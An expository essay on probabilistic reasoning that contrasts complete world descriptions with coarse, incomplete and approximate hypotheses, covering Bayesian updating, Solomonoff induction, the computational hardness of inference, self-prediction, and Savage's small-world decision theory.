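# Coarse-grained and fully specified hypotheses in probabilistic reasoning

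## Worlds, hypotheses and updating

Bayesian epistemology studies how strongly a reasoner should believe things and how evidence should change those beliefs. An ideal Bayesian reasoner spreads probability over complete descriptions of the world, each of which settles every question. Actual reasoners have limited memory, computing time and data, and instead use broad categories, rules that cover only part of what happens, and models that are useful but false. These partial hypotheses only sometimes support coherent beliefs and good decisions.

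People usually answer the question "Will this coin land heads?" with a single number, 50%. *Fair coins tend to land on the same side they started* (Bartoš, Sarafoglou and colleagues, 2023) describes the standard physical model, in which a coin flip is a deterministic process that obeys Newtonian mechanics, and small differences in starting position, force and spin decide the outcome. A complete answer would therefore have to describe whatever produces those differences.

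Albrecht and Phillips (2012), in *Origin of probabilities and their application to the multiverse*, trace the uncertainty in a coin flip back to the nerve cells that carry the signal to flip. The timing of these cells varies by about a millisecond. Their example is a coin one centimetre across, with the hand moving upward at five metres per second and the flip adding another five. A millisecond's error at the launch and another at the catch then add or remove about half a turn, which is enough to swap heads for tails. The timing error depends on how many ion channels (tiny gates in the nerve cell's membrane) happen to be open, which depends on how the surrounding water molecules jostle the cell's proteins. Albrecht and Phillips admit that they have neglected significant factors and offer the estimate as a plausibility argument. They also think the jostling is ultimately quantum-mechanical.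 If so, even a perfect description of the present would not determine the result of the flip, and a complete description of the world would have to include the outcome.

Such a description would be far longer than the one bit that the person calling the coin wants. Lloyd, in *Computational capacity of the universe*, estimates that all the matter in the universe can store about 10⁹⁰ bits, or 10¹²⁰ if gravity is included, and that an accurate simulation of the universe on a quantum computer would need at least that many. By Lloyd's deliberately generous count, all the computers in existence in 2001 held about 10²¹ bits.

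### Worlds, events and partitions

Philosophers call a complete description of this sort a possible world. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Representations of Belief* compares the set of all possible worlds to a giant library in which each volume contains the whole history of one possible reality. It then recommends a less demanding notion, in which a world specifies only the features that matter in the context. Someone who wants to know who the next mayor of Vienna will be does not need to distinguish worlds that differ only in whether the mayor is left-handed. So a *world* here means a description that settles every question under consideration, and a *complete world* means one that settles every question there is. If the only question is how two coin flips land, there are four worlds: HH, HT, TH and TT.

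An *event* (philosophers often say "proposition") is the set of worlds in which it is true. "Exactly one head" is the set containing HT and TH. A *partition* divides the worlds into *cells* so that every world is in exactly one cell. Counting heads gives a partition with three cells: no heads, one head, and two heads. Splitting the one-head cell into HT and TH produces a *refinement* of that partition.

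A refinement can change a forecast. Bartoš and colleagues had 48 people flip coins 350,757 times, and heads came up 50.0% of the time. But when they sorted the flips by which side had faced up at the start, the coin landed on its starting side 50.8% of the time, probably because people make a coin wobble as they flip it. Someone who sees the coin's starting side should therefore give heads a probability of 50.8% if it starts heads up and 49.2% if it starts tails up. The cruder forecast of 50% is the average of the two, and it is right for someone who hasn't looked. Some refinements barely change the forecast. Sorting the flips by the type of coin made almost no difference to how often heads came up, whereas the tendency to land on the starting side varied a good deal between people.

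### Priors, likelihoods and conditioning

A Bayesian reasoner gives each world a *credence*, or degree of belief. These credences are never negative and add up to 1, and the credence in an event is the sum of the credences in its worlds. The reasoner's credences before seeing a piece of evidence are the *prior*, and the credences afterwards are the *posterior*. The *likelihood* of a hypothesis, given some data, is the probability of the data if the hypothesis is true.

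*Conditioning* is the rule that leads from prior to posterior. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* breaks it into steps. The reasoner drops the credence of every possibility that the evidence excludes to zero, multiplies the credences of the rest by a common factor so that they again add up to 1, and then recalculates the credences of events. Two possibilities that both survive keep their ratio. The evidence is true in both, so by itself it gives no reason to favour either. For a hypothesis H and evidence E the procedure amounts to Bayes' rule:

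P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

Suppose a reasoner considers just two hypotheses about a coin. The reasoner starts out 80% confident that it lands heads 50% of the time and 20% confident that it lands heads 70% of the time. The coin then lands heads four times in a row.

| Hypothesis | Prior | Likelihood of four heads | Prior × likelihood | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads 50% of the time | 0.80 | 0.0625 | 0.050 | 0.51 |
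| Heads 70% of the time | 0.20 | 0.2401 | 0.048 | 0.49 |

Four flips can come out in sixteen ways, so the reasoner began with thirty-two possibilities, sixteen under each hypothesis. The evidence eliminates all but two, which have credences of 0.050 and 0.048. Dividing each by their sum, 0.098, gives the last column. The evidence also raises the chance of heads on the next flip from 54% (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.7) to about 60%.

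The arithmetic is easy because the two hypotheses exclude each other, the reasoner treats them as the only candidates, and each assigns a definite probability to four heads in a row. Any of these conditions can fail for partial hypotheses.

### Coarse hypotheses and the missing likelihood

A *complete hypothesis* fixes a probability for every possible sequence of observations. In *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, Rathmanner and Hutter (2011) give the examples of a fair coin, which has a 50% chance of heads whatever has come before, and a deck of cards in a known order, where each next card is certain. A complete hypothesis specifies far less than a complete world. "The coin is fair" assigns a probability to every string of heads and tails, but it leaves out physical details such as nerve cells and water molecules, and it doesn't determine how the next flip will land.

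A hypothesis can fall short of a full and true account in three ways. It may be *coarse*, lumping finer hypotheses together. It may be *incomplete*, leaving some matters entirely open. Or it may be *approximate*, making definite predictions but being false in detail.

Rathmanner and Hutter illustrate coarseness by contrasting the complete hypothesis "The coin will land heads 70% of the time" with the partial hypothesis "The coin will land heads somewhere between 50% and 75% of the time." The second covers a range of complete hypotheses, one for each possible bias. Rathmanner and Hutter point out that a partial hypothesis like this has no defined likelihood. It refers to a set of probability distributions, which assign different probabilities to the data.

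Specific biases within a coarse-grained hypothesis can give very different probabilities to the same evidence. The probability of four heads in a row is about 6% if the coin's chance of heads is just above 50%, and nearly 32% if it is just below 75%. Suppose a reasoner starts with equal credence in "exactly fair" and "above 50% but below 75%". After four heads, the reasoner's credence in the second hypothesis should be anywhere from barely over 50% to about 84%, depending on how that credence was initially spread across the interval.

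Sometimes even the direction of the change is undetermined. A particular sequence of seven flips with four heads has a probability of 0.0078 if the coin is fair, 0.0084 if its bias is 57%, and 0.0049 if its bias is close to 75%. The sequence therefore supports the hypothesis "between 50% and 75%" against the fair coin if most of that hypothesis's probability lies near 57%, but counts against it if most lies near 74%. In a related example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, whether seeing a hundred black ravens should raise one's credence that the next raven will be black depends on how the prior is distributed over the possibilities within that hypothesis.

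A coarse hypothesis therefore needs something added to give it a likelihood, usually a set of *within-cell weights*, the relative probabilities of the finer hypotheses inside it. For example, Bartoš and colleagues represented the coarse claim "Coins tend to land on the side they started" by a distribution concentrated within about a percentage point of 51%, the figure that an earlier physical model had predicted. The data then favoured a same-side bias over no bias by a factor of about 1.8 × 10¹⁷. When they used a richer set of models, in which the bias could differ from person to person, the factor was 2,359. Both factors are overwhelming, but neither measures the support for the English sentence alone, because it has no likelihood without added weights.

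Coarseness is different from both vagueness and uncertainty. A finer hypothesis draws more distinctions: "exactly 70%" is finer than "between 50% and 75%", though both have sharp boundaries. "The coin is roughly fair" is vague, because nobody has decided whether a coin with a 53% chance of heads would count. Stipulating that "roughly fair" means between 48% and 52% removes the vagueness but leaves the hypothesis coarse. Uncertainty belongs to the reasoner. Someone can be almost sure that a coin's bias lies between 50% and 75% but have no idea where in that range it falls. Even a person who is certain that the bias is exactly 70% doesn't know how the next flip will land. Fineness does limit how confident a reasoner can be, because the probability of an event is the sum of the probabilities of its worlds, so a coarse hypothesis is always at least as probable as any finer one inside it.

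### Incomplete and approximate models

Kosoy (2017), in *Forecasting using incomplete models*, considers a sequence of zeros and ones in which every second digit repeats the one before it, so digits 2, 4 and 6 match digits 1, 3 and 5. The rule leaves the odd-numbered digits entirely open. They might come from a fair coin, an extremely complicated physical process, or an opponent who picks them to cause trouble. Kusum (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, gives the more practical example of a model that predicts each item's label once the item is known, but not which items will turn up.

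Kosoy defines an *incomplete model* as a convex set of probability distributions, meaning that any weighted average of two members is also a member. For the repetition rule, the set contains every distribution under which each even-numbered flip copies the one before it. This set is convex because mixing two processes that obey the rule yields another that obeys it.

This looks much like the interval hypothesis, since many distributions fit each. But the possible biases between 50% and 75% lie along a line, so the reasoner at least knows what weighting them would involve. The processes that might generate the odd-numbered flips have no such order, and Kosoy leaves them unweighted, even allowing an adversary to choose among them.

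Kosoy notes that incomplete models can also be true together. For example, "every second flip repeats the one before" and "the first flip of each pair lands heads half the time" are compatible. They are therefore not cells of a partition, and a rule that divides credence among mutually exclusive hypotheses does not apply to them as they stand. Evidence can still refute an incomplete model. If the first two flips are heads and then tails, every distribution in the set for the repetition rule assigns that result probability zero, so the result refutes the rule. If both flips are heads, the probability of that result ranges from zero to one across the distributions in the set.

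An *approximate model* always gives a definite likelihood. For example, "Each flip is independent of the others and has a 50% chance of heads" assigns a probability to every possible sequence. This model is false for the procedure that Bartoš and colleagues used. Each flip within a sequence started from the side on which the coin had just landed, so heads was slightly more probable after heads than after tails. The error is small. They calculate that a gambler who knew the starting side could expect to win about $19 over a thousand one-dollar bets, which matters to a casino but hardly matters to two people flipping a coin over a household chore. Rathmanner and Hutter quote the statistician George Box's remark that "all models are wrong, but some are useful", and observe that a scientific model counts as successful when its predictions are accurate enough for its purpose.

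A posterior is supposed to be the probability that a hypothesis is true, but a reasoner who knows that every hypothesis on the list is false cannot quite interpret it that way. *Realizability* is the assumption that one of the reasoner's hypotheses is true. *Embedded Agency* (2019) defines it as the prior assigning nonzero probability to the environment that generates the observations. Rathmanner and Hutter assume realizability in their account of Bayesian prediction, while Kosoy says it is often unrealistic because it requires the environment to be simpler than the observer.

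## The ideal of complete world descriptions and its cost

Realizability is a demanding assumption, but under it a reasoner whose hypotheses are all complete gets strong guarantees. The argument for complete hypotheses rests on four advantages: every observation has a likelihood, all the evidence is used, every question gets an answer, and the reasoner is sure to learn the truth if it is among the hypotheses. According to this argument, an ideal reasoner should have all four advantages and should therefore spread credence over complete hypotheses.

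A complete hypothesis determines the likelihoods by definition. A coarse hypothesis such as "between 50% and 75%" then causes no difficulty, because the reasoner has already divided credence among the complete hypotheses it contains.

Summarising data can waste evidence. Suppose a machine produces the sequence HTHTHTHT, and someone records only that there were four heads in eight flips. A fair coin gives that count 27% of the time and a machine that alternates always gives it, so the count favours alternation by a factor of about 3.7. The full sequence has a probability of 1/256 under the fair coin and 1 under alternation (starting with heads), so it favours alternation by a factor of 256. A reasoner with complete hypotheses can use the order as well as the count, but those hypotheses cover only the observations under consideration. If clicks inside the machine would reveal how it works,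 a reasoner whose data are strings of H and T still wastes that evidence.

A reasoner with many complete hypotheses answers questions by averaging them. Rathmanner and Hutter write the average, or *Bayes mixture*, as

ξ(x) = Σ w(ν) × ν(x)

Here x is a string of observations, ν(x) is its probability under hypothesis ν, and w(ν) is the prior credence in ν. The probability that the next observation is a, given x, is ξ(xa)/ξ(x). These probabilities can serve any decision about future observations. In one of their examples, a patient has a 10% chance of cancer, missing a cancer costs 1, and treating or testing a healthy patient costs 0.01. Acting as if the patient has cancer has an expected cost of 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009, compared with 0.1 for doing nothing. A doctor who assigned different costs could still use the same 10% probability.

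The guarantee of learning depends on *dominance*, a property of the mixture. Let μ be the true hypothesis. The mixture is a sum of terms that are never negative, and one of them is w(μ) × μ(x), so

ξ(x) ≥ w(μ) × μ(x)

Suppose the source is deterministic, so that μ gives the actual sequence a probability of 1. The mixture's probability for the sequence then never falls below w(μ), however long the sequence gets. That probability is the product of the reasoner's forecasts for each observation, and every forecast below 1 reduces it, so the forecasts can't fall far short of 1 very often. Since a forecast p has a shortfall of 1 − p, which is at most −ln p, the shortfalls over the infinite sequence add up to at most ln(1/w(μ)). If the true source has a prior weight of 2⁻¹⁰⁰, the total is at most 100 ln 2, or about 69.

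Suppose there are only two symbols and the reasoner always guesses the more probable one. The bound then allows at most 100 mistakes. Whenever a guess is wrong, the actual symbol had a probability of at most one half, so the mixture's probability for the sequence falls by at least half. That probability starts at 1 and cannot fall below 2⁻¹⁰⁰, so this can happen at most 100 times.

For sources that involve chance, Rathmanner and Hutter give the same limit, ln(1/w(μ)), on the expected total distance between the reasoner's forecasts and the true probabilities. (They measure distance by squaring the differences between the square roots of the probabilities.) For a fair coin, a reasoner can learn to give heads 50%, even though it can't learn to predict each toss. Whether or not the source involves chance, the bound doesn't determine when the errors occur. They may come late, for example if a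 source follows a simple pattern for a billion steps and then switches to a complicated one. The guarantee also doesn't apply if no hypothesis in the class is true.

### State descriptions

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap built a theory of induction around complete descriptions of very simple worlds. A *state description* specifies, for every individual and every basic property, whether the individual has that property. With 100 patients and one property, "has the disease", there are 2¹⁰⁰ state descriptions, and each is a world in the sense used here.

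Carnap then needed to assign weights to the state descriptions. Equal weights make learning impossible. If the first 99 patients turn out to have the disease, two state descriptions remain, and they differ only in whether the last patient is sick. Because they started with the same weight, the chance that the last patient is sick is still 50%. The guarantee still holds, but it is worthless because each state description has a weight of 2⁻¹⁰⁰, which allows the reasoner up to 100 mistakes on only 100 patients.

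Carnap preferred a different scheme, which divides credence equally among the possible numbers of sick patients, from 0 to 100, and then divides each share equally among the state descriptions with that number. "All 100 are sick" gets a weight of 1/101. "All but the last are sick" gets only 1/100 of that, because its share is split among the 100 state descriptions with exactly 99 sick patients. If the first 99 patients are found to be sick, the chance that the last is sick is 100/101, or about 99%. Both schemes use the same state descriptions, so whether a reasoner learns anything useful depends on the weights.

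### Solomonoff's mixture over programs

Ray Solomonoff, who founded the field of algorithmic information theory, proposed a general way to set the weights in 1964. His hypotheses are computer programs. Imagine a *universal Turing machine*, an idealised computer that can run any program, and feed it random bits from a fair coin. Solomonoff's probability for a string x is the chance that the machine's output begins with x:

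M(x) = Σ 2^(−length of p)

The sum covers every program p whose output begins with x, except programs that add useless bits to the end of a shorter one. A 10-bit program contributes 1/1,024, and each further bit halves the contribution. A very short program can print a million ones, so that string gets a fairly high probability. To print a million bits with no pattern, a program has to contain more or less the whole string, so the probability is around 2^-1,000,000.

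Rathmanner and Hutter show that this preference for simplicity can come from treating programs equally. Take all programs of exactly 20 bits and give each the same weight. If a program needs only 10 bits, the other 10 can be anything without changing what it prints, so it accounts for 1,024 of the 20-bit programs. A program that needs 15 bits accounts for only 32, so shorter programs get more total weight. The weights still depend on the choice of machine, since a program that is short on one machine may be long on another. Switching machines adds at most a fixed number of bits, the length of a program that translates between them, but the theory doesn't guarantee that this number is small.

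An equivalent version, up to a constant factor, is a mixture of probability distributions that gives each computable distribution ν a weight of 2^(−K(ν)). Here K(ν), the *Kolmogorov complexity* of ν, is the length of the shortest program that computes ν. The mixture also includes some distributions that a program can only approximate from below. The total error is at most about K(μ) × ln 2. For a deterministic source whose shortest program has 100 bits, this gives the limit of about 69 worked out above.

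Once some data have been observed, this limit can be far higher than the error still to come. Rathmanner and Hutter imagine a source that repeats one complicated image, which takes about a million bits to describe. Before the first image appears, the limit on total error is about 690,000. After one image, the limit on future errors is tiny, because a program given that image only needs to copy it.

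The class contains every source that a computer could simulate, and the mixture also predicts many sources outside the class well. For example, if a coin's bias is a number that no program can compute, Solomonoff's mixture still predicts the coin nearly as well as a reasoner who spreads credence evenly over all possible biases. But the guarantee may not cover a sequence that combines a simple pattern with uncomputable digits. Oddly, after a long run of ones, the mixture gives a zero a very small probability that is slightly higher if the length of the run is a simple number, such as 1,000,000, than if it is a number like 982,093, because "all ones until the millionth" takes fewer bits to specify.

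### Short descriptions and hard inferences

Grünwald and Halpern show in *Updating Probabilities* how quickly complete worlds become unmanageable. In their example, a computer system reasoning about which of 100 people have a disease starts by treating all 2¹⁰⁰ worlds as equally likely, then receives true statements such as "at least 7 people have the disease". Conditioning is trivial in principle, since the system only has to delete the worlds that each statement excludes. But there are about 10³⁰ worlds, a billion times the number of bits that Lloyd estimated for all the computers of 2001. The example statement excludes 1.27 billion of them, or about one in 10²¹.

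The system could store the statements instead of the worlds. But Grünwald and Halpern say that it may then have to remember a very large number of statements, and that checking whether a world is consistent with all of them may be hard.

The probabilities of all possible worlds can often be stored without listing each one. According to the textbook chapter *The Bayesian Network Representation*, a table that lists a probability for every combination of n yes-or-no variables needs 2ⁿ − 1 numbers. A *Bayesian network* is a more compact format. Each variable has arrows leading to it from its *parents*, the variables on which its probability directly depends, and the arrows never form a loop. For example, whether a patient is sick might depend on whether three particular contacts are sick. Three yes-or-no parents have eight possible combinations, and the network needs one probability for each.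 A network of 100 yes-or-no variables with at most three parents each therefore needs at most 800 numbers. Multiplying the matching probabilities, one for each variable, gives a definite probability for each of the 2¹⁰⁰ worlds.

*Inference* in a Bayesian network means calculating the probability of some variables given the values of others. In 1990 Gregory Cooper proved that exact inference is *NP-hard*. If a method could solve every case in *polynomial time*, meaning time limited by a fixed power of the problem's size, then every problem whose solutions are easy to check could also be solved in polynomial time. Most complexity theorists think no such method exists, an assumption they write as P ≠ NP.

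The proof encodes puzzles as networks. *Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation* (2026) describes the standard puzzle, 3-SAT, as a set of on/off switches and a list of rules, each about at most three switches. One such rule is "switch 4 is off, or switch 7 is on, or switch 9 is on." The goal is to find a setting of the switches that satisfies every rule. *Investigate the complexity of exact inference*, a textbook exercise, outlines the network. Each switch is a variable with a 50% chance of being on. Each rule is a variable that has its switches as parents and is true when their setting satisfies the rule. Further variables can combine the rules two at a time, so that no variable has more than three parents, and the last is true only if the setting satisfies every rule. The probability that this last variable is true equals the fraction of settings that solve the puzzle. A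 solution exists if this probability is above zero, and multiplying the probability by the number of possible settings gives the number of solutions.

NP-hardness concerns how the work grows as networks get larger, and any particular network may be easy. For example, a puzzle with 20 switches and 40 rules becomes a network of 99 variables, but a computer can quickly check all of the million or so settings of the switches.

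Even approximating these probabilities to within a given margin is NP-hard. *Complexity of Inference in Bayesian Networks* (Huggins, 2013) reviews a 1993 proof of this by Paul Dagum and Michael Luby. To see why it is plausible, suppose we add a coin flip to the switches and learn that either the coin landed heads and the switches solve the puzzle, or it landed tails and every switch is off. If the puzzle has G solutions, the probability of heads given this evidence is G/(G + 1), which is 0 if there are no solutions and at least 50% if there are any. An estimate with an error below 25 percentage points would therefore show whether the puzzle has a solution.

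In 2026, algorithms by OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the *Exponential Time Hypothesis*, on which many researchers had relied. It holds that the time needed for the switch puzzle must grow like 2^(δn) for n switches and some fixed δ above zero. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, give the new running time, in which the exponent grows just slightly more slowly than n. They argue that a hypothesis from 1990 is still plausible, under which the exponent cannot be as low as any fixed power below n, such as n^0.99. Cooper's result needs only P ≠ NP, which the new algorithms do not contradict. The algorithms also make no practical difference to a network of 100 variables. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) calculates that algorithms of this type gain nothing on general puzzles with fewer than about 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ switches.

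Inference is fast in some networks, including those shaped nearly like a tree. Researchers measure how close a network is to a tree by its *treewidth*. On a tree, inference takes time proportional to the size of the network, and the standard method's running time grows exponentially with treewidth. *Complexity of Inference in Graphical Models* (Chandrasekaran, Srebro and Harsha, 2012) shows that no other restriction on shape alone can guarantee fast inference, provided that a slightly stronger form of P ≠ NP and a conjecture about graphs are true.

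The difficulty of inference depends on a network's probabilities as well as its shape. Huggins describes a later algorithm by Dagum and Luby that approximates the answers quickly, as long as changing the parents' values never changes a variable's probability by too large a factor. The puzzle network doesn't meet this condition, because its rule variables are certain to be true or false once the switches are set. Adding detail to a description can make approximation harder in the same way. For example, the probability that a coin lands heads is near 50% until the description includes the force, timing and spin that decide the outcome.

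Changing a single number can make a model hard to sample from without making it longer to write down. *Fine-Grained Complexity Across the Computational Phase Transition* (Ju, Liu and Yin, 2026) studies a model in which each site in a network is occupied or empty and no two neighbours are both occupied. A parameter λ controls how strongly the model favours occupied sites. When every site has at most three neighbours and λ is at most 4, a computer can draw approximately correct samples in polynomial time. For any fixed λ above 4, no polynomial-time method works for every such network unless NP = RP, which would mean that randomised algorithms could quickly solve the switch puzzle.

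Making descriptions shorter can even make inference harder. *Fixed-parameter tractable inference for discrete probabilistic programs, via string diagram algebraisation* (2026) considers programs that make random choices. If the programs can define and reuse functions, which makes them much shorter, inference becomes PSPACE-hard, and so at least as hard as any problem in NP. This holds even for programs that make no random choices.

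These results weaken the first premise of the argument for complete hypotheses. Every observation has a likelihood, but the reasoner may be unable to calculate it. In *On the Complexity of Bayesian Signal Processing*, Liu (2026) studies a decision maker who knows exactly how a signal arises from the state of the world, in the form of a randomised circuit, but has no table of likelihoods. Liu proves that, under a standard assumption, choosing the best action after every signal is intractable unless one action is best in every state. This holds even with only two possible signals.

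Accepting only a fraction of the best choice's payoff barely helps if the rule must guarantee that fraction after every signal. Consider a bet on which of two states is true that pays $2 for a right answer and $1 for a wrong one. Someone who ignores the signal always gets at least half of the best choice's payoff. By Liu's theorem, if P ≠ NP, no polynomial-time rule can guarantee 51% of it after every signal. The problem becomes easier if the rule only has to do well on most occasions and the number of possible signals is limited, because the decision maker can then run the circuit many times and rely on the observed frequencies.

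### Why no program can compute Solomonoff's predictor

Inference in a finite network always finishes, though it may take too long to be useful. Solomonoff's mixture M cannot be computed exactly. Computing M(x) would require knowing which programs ever print x, and no general method can distinguish programs that run for a very long time before printing from those that run forever without printing anything.

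A reasoner can approximate M(x) from below by running more and more programs for longer and longer and adding the weight of each one that prints x. The estimate rises towards the true value, but the reasoner never knows how close it is. Predictions are harder to approximate because each is a ratio of two such numbers. If both estimates are too low by unknown amounts, their ratio may be too high or too low.

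Any predictor with Solomonoff's guarantee must be uncomputable, because no computable predictor can learn every computable sequence. Given any computable predictor for sequences of zeros and ones, we can build a sequence by always choosing the symbol to which the predictor assigns the lower probability. This sequence is computable, since we can generate it by running the predictor, yet the predictor gets every symbol wrong. Hilary Putnam used a construction of this kind against Carnap's theory in 1963.

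### A reasoner inside the world

A related argument is that no reasoner can have a complete model of the world it lives in. The reasoner is part of that world, so a complete model has to include the reasoner, and therefore the model itself. A complete model also takes up at least as much room as the thing it represents, so it cannot fit inside a reasoner that is smaller than the world.

A complete description of a world can be much smaller than the world itself. A few lines of code can generate the digits of π forever, and a short program could state the laws and starting conditions of a universe much larger than the computer that stores it. A description can also include the system that stores it, just as programs called *quines* print their own complete text.

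Most things have no short description. There are far fewer short programs than long strings, so fewer than one string in a thousand can be shortened by more than ten bits. If quantum events are random, a complete world includes the outcome of every one and almost certainly has no short description. A complete hypothesis needs only their probabilities, so it can still be short. The argument that complete descriptions take up too much room therefore has some force against complete worlds but little against complete hypotheses.

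A better version of the argument concerns the computation a reasoner needs to use a model. In an interview on the podcast AXRP, Kosoy points out that a reasoner has to work with all of its hypotheses, so each of them must take less computation than the reasoner does. Its hypothesis space therefore can't include a full model of the reasoner itself. If it tried to predict its next move by simulating itself step by step, the simulated reasoner would have to run the same simulation, and so on without end. Shortcuts sometimes exist. For example, people who drink tea every morning can predict tomorrow's drink without simulating their own brains. But there is no guarantee that every question has a shortcut.

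Kosoy also mentions a paradox of self-prediction. If a woman reads a prediction of whether she will raise her hand, and she has resolved to do the opposite of whatever it says, the prediction will be false. A prediction she doesn't see until after she acts can be correct, and if she is inclined to go along with whatever she reads, either prediction will come true.

Forecasting a probability doesn't by itself resolve the paradox. She might raise her hand if the forecast probability that she will raise it is below 50%, and keep it down otherwise. Any forecast below 50% then makes her certain to raise it, and any other forecast makes her certain not to, so no forecast is correct. But if she instead flips a fair coin when the forecast is exactly 50%, that forecast is correct. Reflective oracles, hypothetical devices that randomise their answers in such cases, generalise this solution.

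The paradox has the same structure as the sequence that defeats every computable predictor. In both cases, something with access to a forecast does something other than what was forecast. In either case, a reasoner could still have a true and complete hypothesis. It could write down a program that correctly describes the whole world, including itself, and still be unable to work out what the program implies about its next choice before making it.

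## Decisions framed in small worlds

People usually make decisions without a complete hypothesis about the world, let alone one that includes themselves. They consider a few options and a few things that might happen, and ignore the rest. The statistician Leonard Savage developed the standard theory of rational choice for complete worlds, then asked when it also works for simplified ones.

### States, acts and consequences

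In *Foundations of Statistics*, Savage (1972) describes decisions in terms of states, acts and consequences. A *state* is a world, a *consequence* is anything that may happen to the person deciding, and an *act* is a function that assigns a consequence to each state. In Savage's example, a cook has five good eggs in a bowl and must decide what to do with a sixth, which may be rotten.

| Act | Sixth egg is good | Sixth egg is rotten |
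|---|---|---|
| Break it into the bowl | Six-egg omelet | No omelet, five good eggs wasted |
| Break it into a saucer first | Six-egg omelet, saucer to wash | Five-egg omelet, saucer to wash |
| Throw it away | Five-egg omelet, one good egg wasted | Five-egg omelet |

The cook needs a probability for each state and a *utility* for each consequence, a number that measures how good it is. Suppose the utilities are 10 and 0 in the first row, 9 and 7 in the second, and 7 and 8 in the third. If the egg has an 80% chance of being good, the *expected utility* of using the saucer is 0.8 × 9 + 0.2 × 7 = 8.6. The expected utility is 8 for breaking the egg into the bowl and 7.2 for throwing it away, so the saucer is best. It remains best if the chance of a good egg is anywhere between 1/3 and 7/8.

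Savage starts with preferences among acts, rather than with such numbers, and lays down seven postulates that those preferences should satisfy. One is that the preferences must form a consistent ranking. Another, the *sure-thing principle*, is that states in which two acts have the same consequence should not affect which act the person prefers. Savage proves that anyone who satisfies all seven postulates chooses as if maximising expected utility, with one particular set of probabilities. We can infer these probabilities from the person's choices between bets. Someone who would rather bet on E than on F for the same prize treats E as more probable.

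Savage deals with further uncertainty by splitting states. If the cook doesn't know whether one rotten egg would spoil the omelet, Savage replaces the two states with four. He also treats a series of choices as a single act, such as "break it into the bowl, and in case of disaster have toast". Taken to the limit, this approach would have each person consider everything that might happen and decide once how to live.

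Savage associates this approach with the proverb "look before you leap" and contrasts it with "you can cross that bridge when you come to it". He calls the first principle ridiculous if taken to extremes, because nobody could plan a picnic or play chess that way. In his terms, crossing bridges as they come means restricting attention to a world small enough that one can look before leaping within it. He could not formulate rules for choosing such a world. Bradley (2015), in *Decision Theory with a Human Face*, suggests including the features that the choice depends on. Someone deciding whether to take an umbrella should consider the chance of rain but can ignore dust storms on Mars.

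### Small worlds inside the grand world

In another of Savage's examples, a man named Jones can buy a sedan or a convertible for a thousand dollars, or keep the money. The simplest analysis treats these as three definite consequences, but each is really a gamble. Jones will enjoy the convertible much more if he gets a long vacation somewhere warm, and he will regret buying either car if someone in his family falls ill and he needs the money.

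Savage calls the full set of states the *grand world*. A *small world* starts from a partition of these states, and each cell is one small-world state. Each small-world consequence is an act in the grand world, such as owning a convertible, which turns out well in some grand-world states and badly in others. The consequence's utility is the expected utility of that act in the grand world. This simplification can distort the probabilities.

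Suppose Jones thinks there is a 50% chance that next summer will be sunny. A convertible is worth 3 to him if the summer is sunny and 1 if it isn't, and having no car is worth 0. A ticket that wins the convertible only if the summer is sunny is then worth 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. The convertible is worth 2 on average, so a 75% chance of winning it in a lottery unconnected with the weather is worth 0.75 × 2 = 1.5. Jones is therefore indifferent between the ticket and the lottery. Anyone who inferred his probabilities from these preferences would conclude that he gives a sunny summer a 75% chance.

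For a prize h and an alternative g, Savage's general formula is

Q(B) = P(B) × E(h − g | B) / E(h − g)

Here P is the grand-world probability, Q is the probability implied by preferences in the small world, and E(h − g | B) is how much better the prize is than the alternative, on average, if B happens. In the example, Q(B) = 0.5 × 3 / 2 = 0.75.

Jones's preferences break none of the postulates. He prefers the convertible to nothing whatever the weather, and he ranks all bets on it consistently. (One postulate requires states that can be divided very finely, which a lottery with enough tickets provides.) Savage calls a small world that satisfies the postulates a *pseudo-microcosm*. It is a true *microcosm* only if its probabilities and utilities also agree with those of the grand world. He found, to his surprise, that the utilities always agree. The probabilities agree if

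E(f − g | B) = E(f − g)

for all small-world consequences f and g and every small-world event B with a probability above zero. In other words, the size of one consequence's advantage over another must not depend on which event happens.

Using 75% does Jones no harm as long as he bets only for the convertible. He values the ticket at 0.75 × 2 = 1.5, which is correct. But suppose someone offers him a bet that costs 1.2 and pays cash if the summer is sunny, and the cash is worth 2 to him in any weather. If he uses 75%, he values the bet at 1.5 and accepts. It is worth only 1, so he loses 0.2 on average.

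Adding the cash prize to the small world would expose the problem. Jones prefers a bet on a sunny summer to a 60% lottery when the prize is the convertible, by 1.5 to 1.2, but prefers the lottery when the prize is cash, by 1.2 to 1. This violates Savage's fourth postulate, which requires that the choice of event to bet on not depend on the prize. Savage noted that, given the postulates, his condition has to hold for only one pair of consequences that differ in value. Even so, he could find no way to check it without taking the grand world "much too seriously". He was confident that it holds for numbers drawn from a drum, since they normally don't affect what a car is worth. He thought the risk of being misled by a pseudo-microcosm was remote, but admitted that the lack of a practical test was a reason for caution.

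Ordinary decisions can easily violate the condition that a consequence has the same value in every state. In Bradley's example of health insurance, money may be worth more to people in poor health because they have to pay for help, or less because they enjoy it less. To remove this dependence, the decision-maker would have to describe the consequences in much more detail, including support from friends, public services and their own state of mind. Insurance may also lead people to take less care of their health, whereas Savage's theory requires that the probabilities of the states not depend on the act. Bradley points out that coarse consequences make it easier to say what each act would lead to, but fine ones are needed if their value is to be the same in every state.

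### A simpler version of Savage's system

Savage's proof also needs a *constant act* for every consequence, an act that produces that consequence in every state. In the omelet example, one such act would produce a good six-egg omelet even when the sixth egg is rotten. Gaifman and Liu, in *A Simpler and More Realistic Subjective Decision Theory*, prove that two constant acts, one better than the other, are enough if every act has only finitely many possible consequences. They argue that acts in practical decisions always meet this condition.

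Suppose the cook assigns utilities of 0 and 1 to the consequences of the two constant acts. To find the utility of a six-egg omelet, the cook considers an act that produces the omelet if the sixth egg is good and the 0 consequence otherwise. If the egg has an 80% chance of being good, and the cook is indifferent between this act and a 20% chance of the 1 consequence, with the 0 consequence otherwise, then the omelet's utility is 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25. The cook can find this utility without imagining the impossible case of getting the omelet when the sixth egg is bad.

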